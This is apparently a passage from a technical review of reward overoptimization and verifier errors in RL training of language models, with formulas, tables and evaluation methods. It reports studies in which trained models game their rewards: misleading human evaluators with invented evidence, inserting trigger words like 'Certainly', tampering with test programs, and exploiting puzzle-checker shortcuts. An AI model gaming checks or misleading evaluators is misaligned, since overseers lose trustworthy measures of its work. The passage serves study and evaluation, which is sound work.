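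The researchers also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This doesn't change the model's parameters, but it still selects for the reward model's mistakes. The gain followed a different law, $d(a - b\,d)$, with its own constants. They chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000 and found that it still held at 60,000, which is good evidence that it generalizes beyond the data used to choose it. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a comparable improvement, so a safe distance for one method can't be used to set a safe distance for the other.

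The main limitation is the gold model, which has the same architecture as the proxies and may share some of their errors. The experiment also leaves out any gap between what people choose and what they really want.

### Direct methods and the number of comparisons

Models trained with DPO also improve and then get worse, even though DPO has no separate reward model to overfit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of the KL constraint, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak constraints, most models performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest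 model overfitted almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO hardly overfitted.

Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the form of their best-of-$n$ law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning law. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the rise and fall in win rates than for the exact formula. All the win rates use GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality.

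Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, revised in September 2026, propose one. In their theoretical model, true rewards have a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, a fraction $p$ of all responses suits any given prompt, and the developer has $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$. The gain then satisfies

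$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The smaller of the KL budget and $\ln M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, sets the limit. With too few comparisons, a large KL budget is wasted and leaves room for overfitting. The budget should therefore grow with $\ln M$, so doubling the comparisons justifies raising it by only about 0.7 nats.

A test of the rule used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A curve in $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, so this test can't distinguish the two logarithmic forms, although the larger proxies favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels contained no noise. If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\log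 M}$, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already written. They didn't train any language model against the proxies or use human labels. Reinforcement learning uses more KL divergence, so their budgets don't transfer directly to it. They also used the gold scores to locate each peak. A developer doesn't have those scores and has to find the peak by evaluating the trained model.

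### When the judge has the same tastes

An evaluator who grades responses with the reward model from training will see only the rising curve. A different judge may have the same problem. Let the reward model's score be true quality plus a bias $b_r$, and the judge's score be true quality plus a bias $b_j$. If training changes average quality by $\Delta q$, the two measured changes are

$$\Delta r = \Delta q + \Delta b_r, \qquad \Delta j = \Delta q + \Delta b_j$$

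Suppose response quality falls by 0.5 points, but two scoring models each give longer responses 1.5 points of undeserved credit. Both scores then rise by 1.0 point, and their agreement seems to confirm that quality improved.

Length is the best-known bias of this kind. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO made responses longer throughout training, even after win rates stopped improving. Formatting can also bias a reward. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who says a presentation went terribly. A judge model correctly picks a sympathetic reply over a clinical one, but its stated reason is that the sympathetic reply has a bulleted list. A model trained against that judge could learn to add bullets and leave out the sympathy.

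Public arenas use human judges, but often not careful ones. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, read responses from two models and vote for the better one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) notes that such votes often come from anonymous, untrained people who spend perhaps a minute on them. It also cites evidence that people approve of flawed responses that are assertive, flattering or long.

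Statistical control can remove part of the bias. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark that uses a judge model, reports a length-controlled win rate, and Chatbot Arena introduced a similar correction for length and formatting called style control. In simplified form, both fit a model such as

$$\log\frac{P(\text{win})}{1 - P(\text{win})} = \theta + \gamma\,\Delta L + \phi\,\Delta S$$

where $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between the two responses and $\Delta S$ is the difference in a feature such as the number of headings. The controlled win rate is the one predicted when both differences are zero. Suppose a trained model wins 65% of comparisons with its starting model, and the extra length alone would win 60%. Subtracting the log-odds, 0.62 − 0.41, leaves 0.21, which corresponds to a controlled win rate of about 55%.

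Longer responses are sometimes better because they contain more useful information, and this correction removes some of the credit they deserve for it. If the trained model's responses are nearly always longer, there are few pairs of equal length, and the result depends on extrapolation. The correction also doesn't adjust for features outside its formula, such as a confident tone or an invented statistic. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO itself, win rates still rose and fell, so length was only one cause of overfitting.

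### When people are the judges

Replacing the judge model with people may not solve the problem, because training may also produce responses that mislead people. Wen and colleagues tested this with questions about long passages and with programming problems. For the questions, the model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. They used two reward models for this task, one trained to imitate judgements of such arguments and the other trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest unit tests, a criterion the researchers chose to imitate how people check code.

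The evaluators were 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering and 10 students who could program. They had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage available, or ten minutes to judge a program, and didn't know which model had produced it. The correctness of the answers and programs barely changed after training. The figures in the table are percentages or percentage points, and the last column covers only questions that both the starting and the trained model got wrong.

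| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong responses approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

In the first row, the evaluators' accuracy fell below chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full test suite, while the starting model's program, also wrong, passed 58.3%. The evaluators' tests caught only the starting model's errors. The 6.0-point rise in approval is uncertain by itself, because an unpaired difference with 250 questions per model has a standard error of about 4.5 points.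 The increases in approval of wrong responses are much larger.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the experiment's code. During training, the code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, as assessed using GPT-4o. The reward models did not receive the passage, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right. In a rerun of the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

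Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using a newer language model, written reasoning and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they restored the truncation but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall, and they concluded that the reward hacking had disappeared. This test for reward hacking, which requires accuracy to fall, is stricter than the original claim, which required only that approval rise while correctness stayed the same. They repeated one of the three settings and didn't rerun the human study.

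The original authors reply in a second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that truncation is common in RL software, and that withholding the passage imitates real supervisors, who can't check a long document for every answer. This fairly describes some supervision, but the 2024 paper presented its setup as standard practice and mentioned neither the truncation nor the withheld passage. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when the reward contains almost no information about correctness, but doesn't estimate how often ordinary preference training misleads people. It also shows that people who check answers for a few minutes can miss the problem, which matters for evaluation however the model came to be misleading.

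### Rubrics and what they leave out

A rubric makes the reward more explicit, but a judge model still has to apply it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (May 2026) distinguish the judge's errors from faults in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). They then compared both judges with a panel of three leading models that were not used in training. On medical responses, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria and the strong judge on 92.1%.

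Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it. With the weak judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

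The share could rise even if the model did not get better at fooling the judge, because once real improvement slows, fewer of the new credits are deserved and chance errors make up more of the total. In either case, extra reward becomes a weaker sign of real improvement. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, support this. The model trained with the weak judge peaked there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

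The judges' mistakes were mostly simple. About a third of the wrong credits went to responses that met only one part of a two-part criterion, and another fifth went to responses that were merely on the right topic. The strong judge made far fewer mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

Training with a better judge didn't fix the flaws in the rubric. A panel of three models compared the medical model trained with the strong judge against its starting model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

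The likely reason is that rubrics cover what a response should contain much better than what it should avoid. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that require correctness or forbid something carried 8.6%. Training raised the share of criteria the model met from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group, but the share fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. Responses became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

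Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once and didn't change the weights to test this explanation. Models also made the judgements of overall quality, although the panel agreed with medical and science experts on individual criteria about as much as the experts agreed with one another. Still, the rubric-free judges preferred the shorter responses, so a general bias towards longer responses can't explain their judgements.

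### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Developers want to find a bad reward model before spending compute on training against it. Benchmarks for reward models mostly measure accuracy, the share of prompts on which the model scores the known best response highest. *RewardBench 2* (2025) has 1,865 prompts in areas such as factuality, mathematics and safety, most with one good response and three bad ones.

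RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-$n$ results well. Across 113 reward models, they had a correlation of 0.87 with average performance when each reward model picked the best of 16 responses. They were much less closely linked to results after reinforcement learning. RewardBench 2 tested this by training the same starting model against 17 reward models using PPO, the algorithm traditionally used for RLHF. Low benchmark scores gave some warning of poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced trained models of similar quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the one being trained.

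*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is optimal for best-of-$n$ but can do worse than a less accurate one in RLHF. This is because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose two responses score 0.500 and 0.501. Best-of-$n$ will pick the better one, but with $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective multiplies its odds relative to the other response by only 1.01.

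Newer benchmarks still don't reliably predict rankings after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, compares benchmark rankings with rankings after training. Its rank correlation with PPO results was 0.37, where 1 would mean identical rankings, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two older personalised benchmarks.

Judges with almost the same accuracy can have opposite effects on the models trained against them. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B once with Qwen3-14B as the judge and once with RRM-32B, whose scores were within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. The reward rose in both runs, but the model trained with Qwen3-14B improved on general, science, programming and instruction-following tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. When they checked the judges' stated reasons, they found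 that 37% to 62% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts on the three benchmarks rested on unsound reasons, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B. This difference is a plausible explanation for the opposite results, but it comes from a comparison of only two judges. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and did the checking, and it also scored highest of the judges tested, which may reflect a bias toward its own reasoning.

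More accurate judges can even give worse training results. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of creative writing to imitate a 32-billion-parameter gold model. At every size, judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed with the gold model more often than judges that gave only a verdict. But language models trained with the verdict-only judges wrote better, as judged by the gold model, in seven of eight matched settings.

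The gold model was a verdict-only judge fine-tuned by the same method as the judges that did better, so similar biases could have favored them. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The experiment shows that agreement on a fixed set of stories didn't predict the gold model's later ratings, but not which kind of judge leads to better writing by human standards.

### Looking for the peak

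An evaluator needs at least one judge that was not used in training. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a large model as a judge only for evaluation. It also reports how often that judge finds reward hacking among the responses that the training reward scored above the starting model's, which are the cases that training encouraged. A judge from a different model family, trained on different comparisons, is less likely to share the reward model's biases, though it may still share some.

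As with judges of reasoning steps, people should check this judge on responses from both models, excluding any used to tune its prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 software directories used for tuning, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

For factual or technical tasks, experts should check a sample of both models' responses for correctness, without knowing which model wrote them. The experts need enough time and the relevant documents, which the reward model and hurried evaluators may lack. Ordinary users can rate the same responses separately. If approval rises but correctness doesn't, the share of wrong responses that users approve will show whether the model has become more misleading.

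Evaluators should report win rates alongside response lengths. They can group comparisons by how much longer the trained model's response is, then report the win rate and number of comparisons in each group, including the group with nearly equal lengths. Unlike a single length-controlled win rate, this shows whether the trained model's advantage exists only when its responses are longer.

All of these measurements are more useful when taken at several checkpoints than only at the end. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, the writer trained with a trained judge peaked at an Elo rating (a scale based on wins and losses) of 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. A writer trained with an off-the-shelf judge was rated 542 at that step. Someone who tested the writers only at the end might conclude that training the judge had done harm, although it had produced the better writer earlier in the run.

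The training reward can't be used to identify the right checkpoint. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, it was highest at or near the end, even when the panel's score had peaked much earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less likely the model was to write them without the rubric. As this gap shrank, the panel's score rose, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run, and the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the score's peak. The signal measures how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so it can't be used to detect a bad rubric.

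Choosing the best checkpoint also causes slight overfitting. The highest of ten noisy scores is probably too high, so the evaluator should choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its quality on another.

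## Overfitting to an automatic checker

A model can also overfit to the checker in rule-based training. Unit tests can pass a faulty program, and an answer checker can reject 0.5 because the key has 1/2, although developers have widely assumed that automatic checkers are hard to fool. Some of these errors only slow training, but others train the model to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts, so its score rises while its accuracy falls.

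### False positives, false negatives and J

A false positive is a wrong response that the checker rewards, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that earn the reward, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses that don't. Youden's index, $J$, combines the two:

$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

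A perfect checker has $J = 1$, and a coin toss has $J = 0$. If $J$ is negative, wrong responses earn the reward more often than correct ones.

If a checker rewards 20% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of correct ones, correct responses receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2. The difference, $J$, is 0.7. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so only this difference affects training. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the learning signal is therefore 70% as strong as with a perfect checker.

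Checkers that match answers against a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while test suites and judge models more often accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a judge model had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. $J$ is therefore about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the judge. The false negative rate also depends on a checker's settings. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the key.

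### Random errors

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and not on anything else about the question or the response. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculate that with such errors and large groups, the average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by

$$\frac{J}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Accuracy should therefore rise if $J$ is positive, drift if it is zero and fall if it is negative. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and deliberately flipped some of the checker's verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. Each result in the table averages five runs.

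| False positive rate | False negative rate | $J$ | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The two checkers with $J = 0.3$ show that false positives can do more harm than false negatives. The formula gives the same ranking when the model is usually wrong. At the starting accuracy, $J/\sigma$ is about 1.6 with only false negatives and 0.7 with only false positives, because frequent undeserved rewards increase the standard deviation. With the groups of eight used here, the values are closer, about 0.75 and 0.60.

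Rad and colleagues argue that random errors change how fast a model learns but not the accuracy it eventually reaches. Their runs stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy versions still behind, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have caught up. Their own theory predicts that, with a KL penalty, training settles at an accuracy that depends on $J$, so more steps would not close the gap.

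Models can learn from very noisy rewards. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, the researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes $J$ only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. With 50% flipped, it failed to learn, so the improvement depended on the reward. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

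The effect of errors also depends on how they are distributed within a group of responses. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. When they flipped every verdict in 20% of the groups, the model's score stayed within 1 point of clean training, though the 95% interval allows a loss of 2.9 points. Flipping a whole group exactly reverses its advantages. If each group is flipped with probability $p$, the average advantage is $1-2p$ times the clean one, or 60% of it when $p$ is 20%.

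Flipping the verdicts on 10% of responses individually lowered the score at the best checkpoint by about 4 points, compared with 1 point for flipping 10% of whole groups, though only two runs used individual flips. One likely reason is that when all eight responses in a group are wrong, flipping a single verdict gives one wrong response an advantage of +2.65, while flipping the whole group gives all eight equal rewards and therefore no advantage.

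Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with judge models that predicted whether each program would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for real tests. Each judge had one run, and the judges differed in both the number and kinds of mistakes they made.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Systematic errors depend on some property of the question or the response, but a model cannot cause all of them. For example, if the answer key is wrong on one question, no writing habit will make it wrong on the others. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that replaced correct keys with the model's own wrong answers. The average loss over five mathematics benchmarks grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% of the keys wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

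Other checker errors occur whenever a response has a certain feature, and a model can learn to produce that feature. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built such errors into a checker for long decimal sums, where the true answer is always known. Both models started at about 20% accuracy, and the table gives their percentage accuracy after training.

| Error built into the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
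|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rewards half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers containing a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

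The model avoided the formatting mark and lost almost nothing. With the tolerance for near misses, nearly every response earned the reward by about step 50. Advantages within a group were then zero, so learning stopped. The word "Certainly" had a similar effect, because the model could put it in front of ordinary working. To use the word "python", the model switched to writing code it couldn't run and inventing the output.

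$J$ could not have predicted this collapse. The checker accepted every correct answer, so its false negative rate was zero and $J$ never fell below zero. The rule that a model learns when $J$ is positive applies to random errors, whose rate the model can't increase.

Egashira and colleagues measure whether a trigger accompanies good or bad answers by its conditional advantage. They compute every response's advantage with a perfect checker, then average it over the responses that contain the trigger:

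$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of responses containing trigger $t$, and $A^*$ is the advantage under perfect checking. In the earlier GRPO example, the two correct answers each have an advantage of +1.73, and the six wrong ones each have −0.58. A trigger that appears in one correct and one wrong answer therefore has a conditional advantage of about +0.58, while one that appears only in wrong answers has −0.58.

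The outcome also depends on how often the model already produces the trigger. In tests of three-token phrases, "reason step by" and "let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14. The first appeared in 12.8% of the starting model's responses, and rewarding it reduced accuracy to 2% because the model began repeating its instructions. The second appeared in 5.9%, and accuracy was 89% at the end of training. Each phrase had only one run. An instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote "python" during training was unaffected by the error triggered by that word.

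A checker with a lower error rate can even do more harm. Egashira and colleagues halved the tolerance for near misses by accepting only those on one side of the true value. The checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the trained models were less accurate. They think the one-sided reward pushed the models towards consistently guessing too high or too low. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error.

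A checker's false negatives can change a model's behaviour without much effect on its accuracy. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo repeated English words in a way that fooled the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic, so an accuracy score alone would not have revealed the change.

### Correct answers and hacked answers

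Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, divide the responses that a checker accepts into correct ones and wrong ones, which they call hacks. They assume that the checker never rejects a correct response. If $p$ is the share of all responses that it accepts and $q$ is the hacked share of those, then

$$\text{correct} = p\,(1-q), \qquad \text{hacked} = p\,q$$

Suppose a model gives 40 correct and 5 hacked answers per 100 before training, and 35 correct and 35 hacked afterwards. Its score rises from 45 to 70, although it gets fewer questions right. The hacked share of accepted answers rises from 5/45 (11%) to 35/70 (50%). The false positive rate rises from 5/60 (8%) to 35/65 (54%), so $J$ falls from 0.92 to 0.46 but stays well above zero.

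Correctness falls when the growing hacked share costs more than rising acceptance brings in. With dots for rates of change, the condition is

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

The checker gives correct and hacked answers the same reward. Moya and colleagues show that hacking can reinforce itself, because as hacks become a larger share of the accepted answers, they contribute a larger share of each update.

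The false positive rate can be high even when the hacked share is low. In another of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a perfect checker replaced the faulty one at regular intervals. The model often kept using the trigger, which drove the false positive rate to nearly 100%, but it also learned to include correct working. If such a model is right 95% of the time, only 5% of its accepted answers are hacked. A perfect check every ten steps prevented most of the harm from the trigger "Certainly", but preventing the collapse with "python" required one every two steps.

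Moya and colleagues also prove that an evaluator can't tell from the training record whether any hacks exist if the checker is the record's only source of information about correctness. The record would be the same if every accepted response were correct. Logging more rewards, probabilities or gradients therefore doesn't help. The evaluator has to add information, for instance by having someone work out whether an accepted answer is right.

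They demonstrated this on a small task in which Qwen2-0.5B had to replace digits in a sequence, and the checker looked only at the last two. Each prompt included a hint that would pass this check but was otherwise wrong. After GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the training also used correctness labels for a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were correct. The setup made hacking unusually easy because they had first fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of correct and hacked examples.

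### An experiment with leaky test suites

A test suite is leaky if it accepts some wrong programs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how training on a leaky suite affects a model. The experiment was preregistered, with the main analyses and criteria fixed before the training data existed. Zhang used GRPO to train two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 MBPP tasks, with five seeds and 400 steps for each version. One version's reward came from the original tests, about three per task, and the other's came from about 105 extra tests per task. Zhang then scored both versions on 292 other tasks, using the same kind of extra tests.

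The training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the extra tests. On the held-out tasks, the model trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the one trained with the original tests, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided in advance that a loss below 1.5 points was acceptable, and two other model families also stayed within that margin.

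However, training improved the two versions by only about 2 points on average, so a loss of 0.74 points would be about a third of the gain. The study shows that the leaky tests caused little absolute harm at this scale, but it can't show that they would do as little harm in a run where the model learned more.

The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed at about 15% throughout training. The base models already produced most of these wrong outputs before training. Zhang also trained two of the model families for 800 steps, with three seeds each, and found no increase in the share. This result is convincing for one family, but for the Llama model, the statistical test had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about 4 percentage points.

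A check that takes little compute, run before training, predicted which tasks would produce the most undeserved rewards. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the base model and recorded how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This measure correlated with the share of undeserved rewards during training (rank correlation 0.80). On the tasks it flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

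### Why some checkers lead to collapse

The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment were real attempts that failed on cases the original tests didn't cover. On the task with the most wrong programs, the 55 that were confirmed wrong were all different. Unlike writing "python", which worked on every question, a mistake that passes three tests on one exercise seldom helps on another, so the model had no single trick to learn.

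Some checkers that nobody has sabotaged also allow shortcuts that work on every question. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which a model must find the rule that determines which trains go east, such as having a red car. The checker tests only whether the answer labels the given trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains passes. To detect such lists, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and check the same answer again. A real rule still passes, but a list of the old names fails.

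Two identical base models were trained, one with the original checker as the reward and the other with the renaming check. A gap between the two checkers' scores opened partway through the first model's training and kept growing, but it stayed near zero for the second. This is good evidence that the first model learned the shortcut because the original checker was weak. In tests of released models, GPT-5-mini used the shortcut 0, 32 and 84 times at low, medium and high reasoning effort, so a test at low effort would have missed it.

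Training does not always lead a model to exploit a flaw in its checker. Gupta and Joshi describe ten mathematics runs trained against a judge model, five of which collapsed, mostly into empty responses. In another task they describe, models could tamper with the test program. Two of eight models learned to do so from reinforcement learning alone, and their true performance stopped improving. When researchers first fine-tuned six models on examples of which 1.2% contained this kind of cheating, two began to cheat within 100 steps and their true performance collapsed. One clean run, or a clean result from a different starting model, is therefore weak evidence that a checker is safe.

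Zhang's models were also small, and their training runs were short. A larger model might find a shortcut that works across many test suites, such as recognising which cases the tests usually leave out. The experiment shows only that models don't always learn to hack leaky tests.

### Error rates before and after training

A checker's error rates depend on the responses it grades, and training changes those responses. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge working without an answer key correctly rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger one's. The judge also rejected 49.0% of correct responses on hard problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest. The comparison between the two models did not involve reinforcement learning, and nobody has established how much ordinary answer-key checkers deteriorate during training. Even so, it is not enough to measure a checker's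 error rate once, on old outputs.

The evaluator should score both the starting and the trained model with an independent checker that developers have not used as a reward or to choose a checkpoint. This checker should test something the training checker leaves out, such as many more inputs for a program, or new names or examples for a rule.

Changes in the gap between the two checkers' scores during training are more informative than the gap's final size. In Zhang's study, wrong programs earned rewards from the start, and their share did not grow. In Helff and colleagues' study, the gap widened as the model learned the shortcut. Measuring the gap only after training could not distinguish these cases.

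People can then estimate the checker's error rates from samples of accepted and rejected responses. Suppose the training checker accepts 700 of a trained model's 1,000 responses. Reviewers examine 200 of the accepted responses and find 100 wrong, so about 350 of the 700 are hacked. They examine 200 of the 300 rejected responses and find 10 correct, so about 15 of the 300 are correct. The model is therefore right about 365 times rather than 700. The false positive rate is about 350/635, or 55%, and the false negative rate is about 15/365, or 4%. Repeating this for the starting model shows how much of the reported gain is real and whether the checker is less accurate on the trained model's responses.

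Reviewing only accepted responses would give the hacked share but miss the false negatives, and with them any format gain.

### When the independent checker is wrong

The independent checker will make mistakes too. When Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests, only 47.6% turned out to be wrong (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). The others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, time limits or differences in convention. The share was 68.8% and then 59.9% in earlier versions of the audit, and it fell as the review identified more causes that were not the model's fault.

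An imperfect checker can still measure a change correctly if its error rates are the same for both models. At a true accuracy of $a$, its score is

$$s = \text{FPR} + J a$$

With both error rates at 10%, $J$ is 0.8, and a fall in true accuracy from 40% to 35% appears as a fall from 42% to 38%. The measured change is smaller than the true one but in the right direction. If training also raises the checker's false positive rate to 20%, the trained model scores 44.5%, and the fall looks like an improvement.

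A model can learn to fool an independent checker even if that checker played no part in training. Gupta and Joshi describe models that were trained against reasoning judges and produced responses that also fooled the stronger judge the researchers used as their standard. Adding more judges may not solve the problem, because one study found that nine leading judge models together provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

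So the evaluator also needs to measure the independent checker's error rates on each model's outputs. Solving the formula for $a$ then gives the corrected accuracy, which in the example is $(0.445 - 0.2)/0.7$, or 35%. Reviewers should examine some responses that both checkers accept, as well as those on which they disagree, because both checkers may wrongly accept the same response. Reviewers can make mistakes too. If they find no errors in 200 randomly chosen accepted answers, the hacked share could still be as high as about 1.5% at 95% confidence.

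## Confidence, abstention, variety and instruction-following

Even a perfect checker records only whether an answer is right. Training against it can make a model more accurate but worse at indicating when it may be wrong, declining questions it can't answer, giving varied responses or following instructions about how to respond. Preference training can have the same side effects, which capability scores don't measure.

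### Confidence and accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

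$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

The table shows the calculation for an invented model that has given 1,000 answers.

| Average confidence | Answers | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | 50% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 200 | 60% | 15 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 700 | 75% | 20 | 14.0 |

The ECE is 17.5 points, or 0.175. A low ECE doesn't mean the confidence is useful. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero, but nobody could use its confidence to pick out the wrong answers.

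Confidence can mean either the probability a model assigns to its answer or the number it states when asked. Pretrained models' probabilities are often well calibrated, but the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) warns that preference-trained models may lose this calibration.

Rewarding correct answers can have the same effect. Suppose a calibrated model gives one answer to some kind of question 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, and each is right that often. Its accuracy is $0.7^2 + 0.3^2$, or 58%. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and $\beta = 0.1$, the model that exactly maximises the KL-penalised objective gives the more likely answer 99% of the time. Accuracy rises to almost 70%, but the model now assigns 99% probability to answers that are right 70% of the time.

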